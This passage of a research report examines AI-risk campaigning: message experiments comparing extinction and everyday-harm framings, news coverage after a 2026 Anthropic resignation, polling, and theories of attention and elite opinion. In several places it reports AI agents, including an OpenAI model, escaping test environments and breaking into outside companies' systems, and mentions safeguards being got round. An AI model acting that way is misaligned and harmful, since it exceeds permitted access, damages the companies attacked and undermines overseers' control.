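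That condition is a problem for PauseAI because few people could explain how PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and Pull the Plug differ. Even a sympathetic reader of the fundraising appeal warned that PauseAI and PauseAI US would share a reputation, whatever their legal status, unless one of them changed its name. A hotel protest by Pull the Plug might therefore reduce support for PauseAI, even if the same protest by a group with an unrelated name would have increased it.

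The attack on Altman's home did not visibly stop PauseAI from growing. Two months later, about 200 people a month were still applying to volunteer, and its November march in London was its largest yet. Nobody knows how many more would have joined without the attack, or how many politicians quietly decided not to be seen with the group.

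## Which descriptions of AI risk move people to act

In most message tests, people respond more to everyday harms from AI, such as lost jobs or danger to children, than to warnings of human extinction. Some campaigners have concluded that they should stop leading with extinction. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of the tests measured what people thought of a message rather than what they did after reading it.

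### How a message experiment works

Campaigners can describe AI as a threat to wages, to children or to human survival, and each description suggests different culprits and remedies. To find out which works best, researchers randomly split people into groups and show each group a different text. Randomisation should make the groups similar in age, politics and level of worry at the start, so any later difference between them probably comes from the texts. A control group reads nothing, or something irrelevant, so researchers can see what people would have done anyway.

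In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask 3,000 people to sign a petition for AI regulation. Of the 1,000 who read nothing first, 10% sign, compared with 13% of the 1,000 who read about extinction and 15% of the 1,000 who read about jobs. The extinction text therefore adds 3 percentage points and the jobs text adds 5. Without the control group, who read nothing, the researchers would know only that the signing rate was 2 points higher for the jobs text than for the extinction text. They couldn't tell whether the extinction text had encouraged people to sign, put them off or made no difference.

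What the researchers count also matters. They can ask people whether they would sign a petition, which measures stated willingness, or give them a real petition and see who signs.

### What the tests found

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make the best-known case against extinction messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

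In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a larger trial with 3,467 adults in Britain. It was randomised and preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm on how willing it made people to act. The scores below come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology entrepreneur who wants campaigners to lead with other harms.

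| Harm | American test, October 2025 | British trial, March 2026 (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | not tested | 100 |
| Loss of jobs | highest | 58 |
| Harm to children | high | not tested separately |
| Harm to relationships | not tested separately | 38 |
| Human extinction | lowest | 14 |

The top harm in the British trial scored exactly 100, so the index probably scores each harm relative to the most mobilising one. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers everyone in the trial and doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often.

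Extinction ranked last in both studies, but their results on jobs differ. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a possible reason. People in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own as political, and thought it was up to them to retrain. Worry about jobs may therefore help a message rank well against others more than it moves people to act.

The American test had no control group, and its method would rank some message last even if all 18 moved people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The mental health theme, for example, scored badly largely because of one line about AI being a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real.

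A bigger problem for research on mobilisation is that both studies report averages, but very few people ever campaign. If 1,000 people compared a message about jobs with one about extinction, 900 might prefer the jobs message and then do nothing, while five of the 100 who preferred the extinction message joined a campaign group. The average would favour the jobs message, even though only the extinction message led anyone to join.

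Neither study seems designed to please a sponsor. Two of the four people who wrote the American paper work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to engage the public on AI risk, and the paper names no outside funder. They say that warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so the result went against their own experience. Social Change Lab used Manifund, a website where projects seek grants, to ask for $52,750 towards its research. It listed the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the Climate Emergency Fund and the craigslist Charitable Fund among its backers over the previous year.

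### Why extinction might be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own mortality become defensive and cling to what they already believe. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI feel unrealistic, and that people engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for any of these explanations in the case of AI.

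The idea that people avoid messages about death fits their own results rather poorly. Messages about children did well, even though focus-group members kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped when the press reported such deaths, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed low. Parents may react differently to the thought of a child's death than to their own, but messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill the reader, also did better than the extinction messages.

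Distance is a better explanation than reminders of death, because vague messages seem to do badly even when they are cheerful. The consultancy Teneo tested arguments in favour of AI on 2,004 British adults in a randomised survey. According to its report, *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a modest promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service beat more dramatic visions of how AI might transform society.

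Many people may also not believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans using dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. In late July, its script supported the claim of catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering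 to them.

This is suggestive, but Engagious changed other things between the two rounds and had no control group. In the August script, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. The summary doesn't name a client, though the firm's recommendation of a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" suggests the client favoured regulation. If Engagious is right about the hack, the American ranking of October 2025 may already be out of date, since extinction messages could have become more believable the following summer.

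Helplessness is the hardest explanation to test. Someone may believe the warning and still see nothing useful to do about it. Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies public communication, described AI to people as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and has no awareness or consciousness. According to the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), people who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured and began to talk about it as a technology that humans can control.

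This was a success for FrameWorks because it wants the public to concentrate on biased AI in policing, child welfare and healthcare. It is a serious problem for anyone campaigning on extinction risk, since the description that made people feel in control also took away their fear. The description may also reassure people for a bad reason, because whether a model is conscious has little to do with whether it can escape a test and break into another company's computers.

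FrameWorks tested its frames in three randomised surveys of 7,867 American adults, with control groups that read nothing. The effects were modest. Comparing AI to an echo of society's biases raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by about 2%, or 6.5% if the text added that AI echoes the interests of the powerful. FrameWorks also asked people about policies and how much a candidate's position on regulating AI mattered, but the graphs it published to support its advice show only how well people understood AI, so they are poor evidence about what moves people to act.

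The surveys are also old, as FrameWorks ran them between July 2022 and March 2023. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026), a guide for campaigners, still recommends a similar definition and warns against metaphors in which AI "thinks" or "decides". The MacArthur Foundation supported an earlier stage of the work, and FrameWorks Institute (2021) described the wider project as a partnership with the foundation's technology programme.

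### What people say and what they do

The best evidence on whether changing minds leads to action comes from a study of causes other than AI risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models spend about seven minutes trying to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked to an AI model about something neutral. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The two experiments included 14,779 people in total, and the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

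The researchers then compared different versions of the conversation. The versions that did most to increase support for a petition did not win the most signatures, though they should have if persuasion leads to action. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight versions in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Neither correlation was large enough to distinguish from zero.

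These figures are imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. In the first experiment, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5. The effects of particular kinds of conversation are stronger evidence. In that experiment, conversations packed with facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other conversations, but raised signing by 12 percentage points, against 13. In the second experiment, the factual approach was the best of eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures.

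Even the worst approach raised signing by 16 points, while the best, which combined all the others, raised it by 24. So the choice of technique mattered less than getting someone to sit through a persuasive conversation at all. Asking people to plan when and how they would act worked better than telling them that their action would make a difference. The latter was not among the top three approaches, which is weak evidence that helplessness is not the main obstacle.

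Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters. Most of the public already wants frontier AI regulated, and roughly a third of Americans seem seriously worried about extinction, so campaigners may gain more by asking these people to act than by looking for a message that appeals to everyone else.

We can draw only limited conclusions about AI campaigns from this. The participants were paid to pay attention, and signing a petition takes far less effort than spending a day marching. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared action with support for a petition, which differs slightly from stated willingness to act.

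A climate experiment comes closer to testing stated willingness against behaviour. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with Extinction Rebellion, of advertisements to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People told the researchers that a gentle, polite climate message would motivate them. But according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, the advertisements that did best told people what to do and showed them images of climate damage.

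Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which message would move them, and people were bad at predicting this, at least when judged by clicks on advertisements, which are a weak measure of activism. The low rank of extinction is therefore decent evidence that most people dislike the message, but much weaker evidence that it fails to recruit.

### The case for saying it plainly

Some campaigners think that playing down extinction is a mistake whatever the message tests show. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, argues that people treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. He suspects that many people who work on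 AI policy feel uncomfortable saying something so far from the consensus and mistake their discomfort for evidence that listeners would react badly.

There is some evidence that audiences are receptive to warnings about existential risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, where Soares gave a talk followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody restrains its development, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

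People who attend a talk about extinction, however, are not typical. This audience started at 50%, whereas the median American in Rethink Priorities' survey put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 15%. There was no control group, and nobody measured whether the audience did anything afterwards. The survey is still some evidence against the idea that people automatically recoil from the subject.

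Jacob Coxon's resignation is a more striking case. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* This was a very blunt extinction message, and PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups surged that same week.

Coxon's credibility may have mattered as much as the words. Altman and Amodei had also warned of catastrophe, but they went on building AI, so their warnings are easy to dismiss as marketing. Coxon had given up a job at a leading AI company and insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed about the danger. The importance of credibility would fit with the July focus groups, where warnings from company heads did not move the conservatives.

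This was not an experiment, though, and several things happened at once. The Hugging Face hack was recent news, and the resignation received enormous coverage. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, researchers at safety nonprofits quickly amplified Coxon's statements, and critics saw a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that would favour the biggest companies. A randomised test could separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message by showing people the same warning attributed to different people, such as a chief executive, a researcher who has resigned and a union leader.

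The sign-ups are also consistent with the message tests, because a few hundred volunteers are too few for a survey to detect. Extinction could be the least persuasive message for the general public and still be the best one for recruiting committed activists.

### Which message suits which demand

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with jobs and children, then turn the public pressure into rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, anger about a chatbot's part in a suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for harm. A regulator with those powers could later use them on more dangerous systems. They admit that the plan could stall if politicians satisfy parents with only an age limit on chatbots.

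Engagious recommends combining both kinds of message in one story. Its script starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face hack, and only after that raises the possibility of catastrophe. It ends with specific rules, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". In the first round, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

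Campaigners for a global pause probably need to convince people that AI could cause extinction, while those who want testing and incident reports may not. A pause would mean giving up or delaying benefits that many people want, and few would accept that to protect children from chatbots when a narrower rule could do it. A pause campaign that recruits people over everyday harms may therefore have more supporters but fewer who back a pause.

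### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The AI ethics camp objects to extinction warnings for a different reason, arguing that they distract from present harms. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes their editorial.

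*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments conducted with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated various dangers on criteria including AI's ability to cause them, their likelihood and their severity.

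Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was borderline statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it, so it looks more like chance than a real effect.

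These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. Legislatures and foundations have limited time and money, and what they spend on one danger is not available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on institutions as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can push documented harms out of view. Settling the question would require records of what regulators, funders and legislators worked on before and after extinction became a prominent concern.

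## News coverage and triggering events

Outside message experiments, people hear about AI risk mostly through the news, which covers the subject in bursts. The largest burst so far began on 8 September 2026, when a little-known researcher resigned from Anthropic.

### Three theories of attention

Agenda-setting is the theory that news coverage affects which issues people think about more than what they think of them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested it in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters to name the main issues, then measured how much coverage each issue got. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.97. But journalists might have been covering what voters already cared about. In 1982 Shanto Iyengar and two colleagues ruled this out by showing people a week of secretly edited television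 news. People who saw extra stories about weak American defences came to see defence as a more important problem. Coverage of AI could therefore make the issue more salient, and perhaps prompt action, without changing anyone's opinion.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies triggering events, which he calls "focusing events". These are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Birkland compared natural disasters with oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's political effect depends partly on who is ready to use it. For example, environmental groups can campaign on an oil spill, but there is no equivalent movement against hurricanes.

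In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public attention to a problem rises and fades. At first, experts worry about the problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are initially confident that society can solve the problem. Next they realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Some get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. Finally another issue takes over, although any new agencies and programmes usually survive, and the problem gets somewhat more attention than it did before the alarm.

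### From a resignation to late-night television

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, the best known of several cases that summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of such fast progress in AI, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

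Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. He announced his departure in seven posts on X, the first of which appeared 18 minutes after an exclusive in The Wall Street Journal, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). Coxon had written the thread in advance, revised it several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon*. He hoped it would go "a bit viral".

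Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence behave as intended. Stanciuc had reported the reply by the next morning, so it must have come within hours.

The first post got more than 90 million views in 24 hours and 169 million by 13 September, then the count almost levelled off at about 171 million. View counts overstate how many people read the post, because X can count the same person more than once and a view may be only a glance while scrolling.

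Television picked up the story immediately. Coxon appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and the podcaster Joe Rogan interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had been giving similar warnings since 2024. *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how far the subject spread that week. Jimmy Kimmel discussed it on late-night television, and the actor Matt Damon and the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers also commented. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Two parents questioned the congressman Josh Gottheimer about AI at his daughter's field hockey game. In an example of agenda-setting, a worship leader at a Bible study group in Miami told the pastor that "this feels next level because it's everywhere in the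 press now".

Some of this attention led to action. Besides the jump in PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups, Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit funded mainly by grants, received several individual donations within two days, one of them for $40,000. Nate Soares's publisher told him that his book on extinction had sold more copies that Wednesday than it usually did in a week. But a counsellor in Detroit who sent the CNN interview to her friends found that only a few agreed with her, and an executive coach who spoke to about a dozen chief executives at a Bay Area event found none who took the threat to humanity seriously.

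### Why earlier warnings did not break through

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. The table compares it with three of the earlier warnings.

| Warning | Wording | After the Hugging Face hack? | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | No | 6.1 million |
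| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | No | about 1 million |
| Open letter from over 1,100 AI company employees, July 2026 | Asked for tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development | Yes | not reported |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Yes | about 171 million |

Sharma's resignation post got about a sixth as many views as Leike's, although AI was a much bigger political issue by 2026. So the reach of a resignation depends on more than public concern about AI.

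Many journalists credited the accumulated incidents. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, reports a colleague's suggestion that the Hugging Face hack gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue when they were already uneasy about data centres and jobs. The hack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than a resignation does. But it was already public when the July letter appeared, and that letter caused no comparable alarm. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the hack. It probably did more to prepare journalists than the public, because journalists could now illustrate a warning about rogue AI with a real break-in.

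Coxon's wording was also much plainer than that of the other three. Leike criticised one company's priorities, and Sharma warned of peril from AI and other things. But plain wording alone had not been enough to reach a wide audience. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement used the word "extinction", and Soares's book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, yet Soares told the Journal that the message "never broke containment until now".

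paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because senior people at the companies confirmed what Coxon had said instead of staying silent. Hubinger replied early enough to have influenced most of the views. His support also answered an obvious objection, which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made by comparing Coxon to an air-conditioning technician giving opinions on climate change. Coxon had worked on pretraining and had been at Anthropic for about four months, whereas Hubinger's job was to study the danger. Not all the confirmation came from inside, however. Joe Benton, who called the account "broadly accurate", had left Anthropic in late August, according to Hindustan Times. And the July letter had far more insiders behind it, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so insiders' agreement seems to attract attention mainly when they are agreeing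 with something shocking.

Coxon's personal sacrifice may have helped the thread spread a little. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept his OpenAI shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But the thread had already gone viral before he gave the interview about his shares, so the sacrifice can't explain the first rush of views.

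Organised amplification helped the thread spread at first. Kokotajlo shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes, and three accounts that cover AI policy had quoted it within 15. Well-known people from outside the field followed, including the investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devinden istifa etti, uyardı*. Critics have called the whole alarm manufactured, but much the same network had promoted similar warnings for years with far smaller results.

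The approaching US midterms are a weaker explanation. They gave American politicians a reason to comment, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. But a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence just as quickly.

Luck may have mattered more than any of these explanations suggest. Lichtenberg points to the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more people repeat it. Such a cascade can spread true and false claims equally well, and small accidents can start one. In a 2006 study, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let thousands of people download songs by unknown bands in eight separate online "worlds", where people could see only what others in their own world had downloaded. Different songs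 became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most of the others could rank almost anywhere.

Coxon's warning may have succeeded because it made a blunt claim soon after a real incident. This explanation fits the record best, since each of the other three warnings lacked the bluntness, the recent incident or both. But it was devised after the fact to explain a single success, and campaigners who copied Coxon's wording and timing could easily get only the million views that Sharma got.

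### What the polls picked up

Reuters/Ipsos had been asking Americans since March whether AI was having a negative effect on society. In August 36% said it was, and in the poll that ended on 20 September 39% did, the highest figure so far. Each result could be off by about three points. The change between two polls is less certain than either result, because both can be wrong. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is

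√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

so the real change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. The poll fits a small increase in negative views, or none at all.

In the same September poll, 69% of adults said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and there is no earlier figure for comparison. Even so, agenda-setting theory would predict this combination of widespread reported attention and a barely detectable change in opinion. The share of voters who feared for humankind's future had not grown by October either.

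YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings. In an earlier YouGov poll, 75% of Britons were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, 29% of them very concerned. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, the proportion who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks also fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. A rise in worry in September might therefore have been part of a longer trend.

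In another British poll, by Opinium, almost one in four people said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third said so. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons were still using AI every week the following month. People are poor judges of why they do things and can easily claim to have cut down on something alarming, so records of actual use would be better evidence.

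No before-and-after poll can isolate Coxon's effect, because several other events between the August and September surveys could each have moved opinion by three points. On the day he resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists the events that followed: on 10 September Anthropic described how criminals and others had got round its safeguards; that weekend company heads called for a slowdown; on 16 September OpenAI disclosed more safety breaches; and on 18 September Google announced that its models had hacked three companies in May.

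Comparisons between different pollsters are even less reliable. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that September "did move the numbers". It compares an October 2025 YouGov survey, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, with a Politico figure of 63% from the week after the resignation. But Politico's 63% included people who saw only a "moderate" risk, so the ten-point difference could come entirely from the wording.

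A change in how pollsters recruit respondents could also be mistaken for a large change in opinion. In one poll whose participants signed themselves up, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out polls whose participants sign themselves up.

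A survey that was already under way when Coxon resigned might provide better evidence. Researchers could compare people interviewed just before 8 September with similar people interviewed just after, which would leave much less time for other events to affect the results. However, this comparison would measure the effect only over a few days.

The rush of AI coverage in 2023 may have changed American opinion more. In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI hardly moved between November 2021 and December 2022, then jumped to 52% by August 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026, well before Coxon resigned. ChatGPT's release and the two open letters came during or just before that rise, so coverage may have had a large effect, although many people were also trying chatbots for the first time. If coverage caused the rise, its effect outlasted the burst of attention,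 and fewer people may have been left to persuade by September 2026.

### How journalists frame AI

Coverage can also influence what people think the problem is and who they think should solve it. For most of AI's history, the press has covered it as a business story. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that nearly 60% of articles about AI in six British news outlets were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets put more emphasis on economics and geopolitics, including automation and national security, and left-leaning ones on discrimination and privacy. The coverage therefore already included job losses and competition with other countries, but mostly as side issues to companies' products. Readers of an article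 about a new product learn about something they could buy or invest in, but little that they could vote on.

American studies found a similar pattern. Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Tsai and Su Yeon Cho (2019) found that newspapers mostly covered AI under business and technology and mentioned benefits more often than risks, though they described the risks more specifically. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) analysed 30 years of New York Times articles and found that coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but that worry about losing control of AI and about its effect on work had grown.

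Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, coverage rose tenfold, journalists turned more to experts and political leaders, and the articles associated AI more closely with danger. Catastrophe was therefore an established theme in the news three years before Coxon resigned.

All these studies predate 2026, so they can't show which frame dominated coverage that September. The coverage included several. Garfinkle used the business frame, moving quickly from the danger to what public fear might mean for the companies' planned share listings. When reporters asked President Trump about extinction, he talked about the danger of not winning at AI. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the journalist Bode (2026) accuses the press of falsely telling the public that software had gained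 human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone, and thinks the industry encouraged this. The accusation fits the worst coverage better than it fits Coxon, whose best-known posts were about what AI systems could do, such as hacking and acquiring power, not whether they were aware.

News coverage still depended on industry sources. The main voices in the catastrophe story were a former Anthropic employee, a current one and the heads of AI companies. Some journalists also consulted people outside the industry. According to SmarterArticles, the Guardian's Robert Booth spoke to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and to Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a distraction.

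Much of the coverage was also about Coxon himself, including his Maths Olympiad medals and a student trip to buy hundreds of chicken nuggets. This focus could affect mobilisation. In later experiments, Iyengar found that viewers tend to hold individuals responsible for a problem when television presents it through particular people and events, and are more likely to blame society or government when it presents the wider context. A profile of a researcher may therefore attract more readers than a report on regulation but lead fewer of them to demand a law.

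### Whether attention lasted

AI stayed in the news through the autumn, but the evidence on how much attention people paid to it is patchy. In mid-November, the AI commentator Zvi's *AI #195* covered Anthropic's share listing, a protest at the company and another rise in cyber incidents. By early December, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*, an apparently AI-aided attack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Anthropic was delaying its next model for safety reasons.

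Attention to extinction in particular seems to have fallen. On 5 November the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report alarmed specialists but came out two days after the midterms, when election news dominated. That month Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, said he saw a reasonable chance that AI would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. His warning was more urgent than Coxon's and came from a more senior figure, but it seems to have drawn far less attention.

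In Gallup's survey of 4–19 November, about 20% of respondents named the cost of living or inflation as the most important problem facing the US, and 16% named the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*. AI was not among the leading answers that UA.News reported.

This looks like the start of Downs's decline, but an election and a share listing could have pushed extinction out of the news even if nobody was bored of it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes something closer to boredom, a cycle in which frightening reports about AI agents appear and "debunkings" quickly follow. Readers who see this repeatedly may stop paying attention to either. Wikipedia's published daily page views would show how long the tenfold rise in September lasted.

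Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if most people were not suffering from the problem, if its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to stay in the news. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, since few people have suffered serious harm from it and half of Britons use it every week. It doesn't obviously meet the third, because AI companies keep releasing more powerful models and these have repeatedly broken into computer systems, whereas pollution in 1972 looked much the same from one month to the next.

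## Agreement and division among elites

In the two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the leaders of four big AI companies backed slower development, while the head of Nvidia, the American president and the Chinese government attacked the warnings. The political scientist John Zaller's theory of public opinion implies that people follow elites when elites agree, and divide along party lines when elites do. Theories of protest suggest instead that a split among elites gives campaigners an opportunity.

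### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller argued that people form most of their political opinions from what elites say in the news. A message can change someone's mind only if the person receives it, meaning that they hear and understand it, and then accepts it. So

chance of a change of opinion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it

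People who follow politics closely receive more messages. They are also better at rejecting the ones that clash with their values or their party, because they know which side each message comes from.

Suppose a Democratic senator calls for a pause on AI, and three Republican voters have no firm view. The voter who pays little attention to politics has a 20% chance of hearing the call, but an 80% chance of agreeing with it if she does, because she doesn't know that her party disagrees. The most attentive voter will almost certainly hear the call and dismiss it. The table uses invented numbers for this case and two variations.

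| | Low attention | Middle attention | High attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat calls for a pause and Republicans object | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Leaders of both parties call for a pause | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| A Democrat's call dominates the news for weeks and Republicans object | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 |

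In the original case, the middle voter is the most likely to change her mind because she follows politics closely enough to hear the senator but not closely enough to be sure of rejecting the idea. If both parties' leaders agree, the attentive voter has no reason to resist and becomes the most likely to change her mind. If the message is everywhere, even people who ignore politics hear it, and they change their views the most. Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, gives presidential elections as an example of such intense messages.

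The model also assumes that people answer pollsters based on whatever considerations are on their minds at that moment. Someone thinking of three reasons for a pause and one against would have a 75% chance of supporting it. This would help explain why answers about AI vary so much with the question.

### Following the elites

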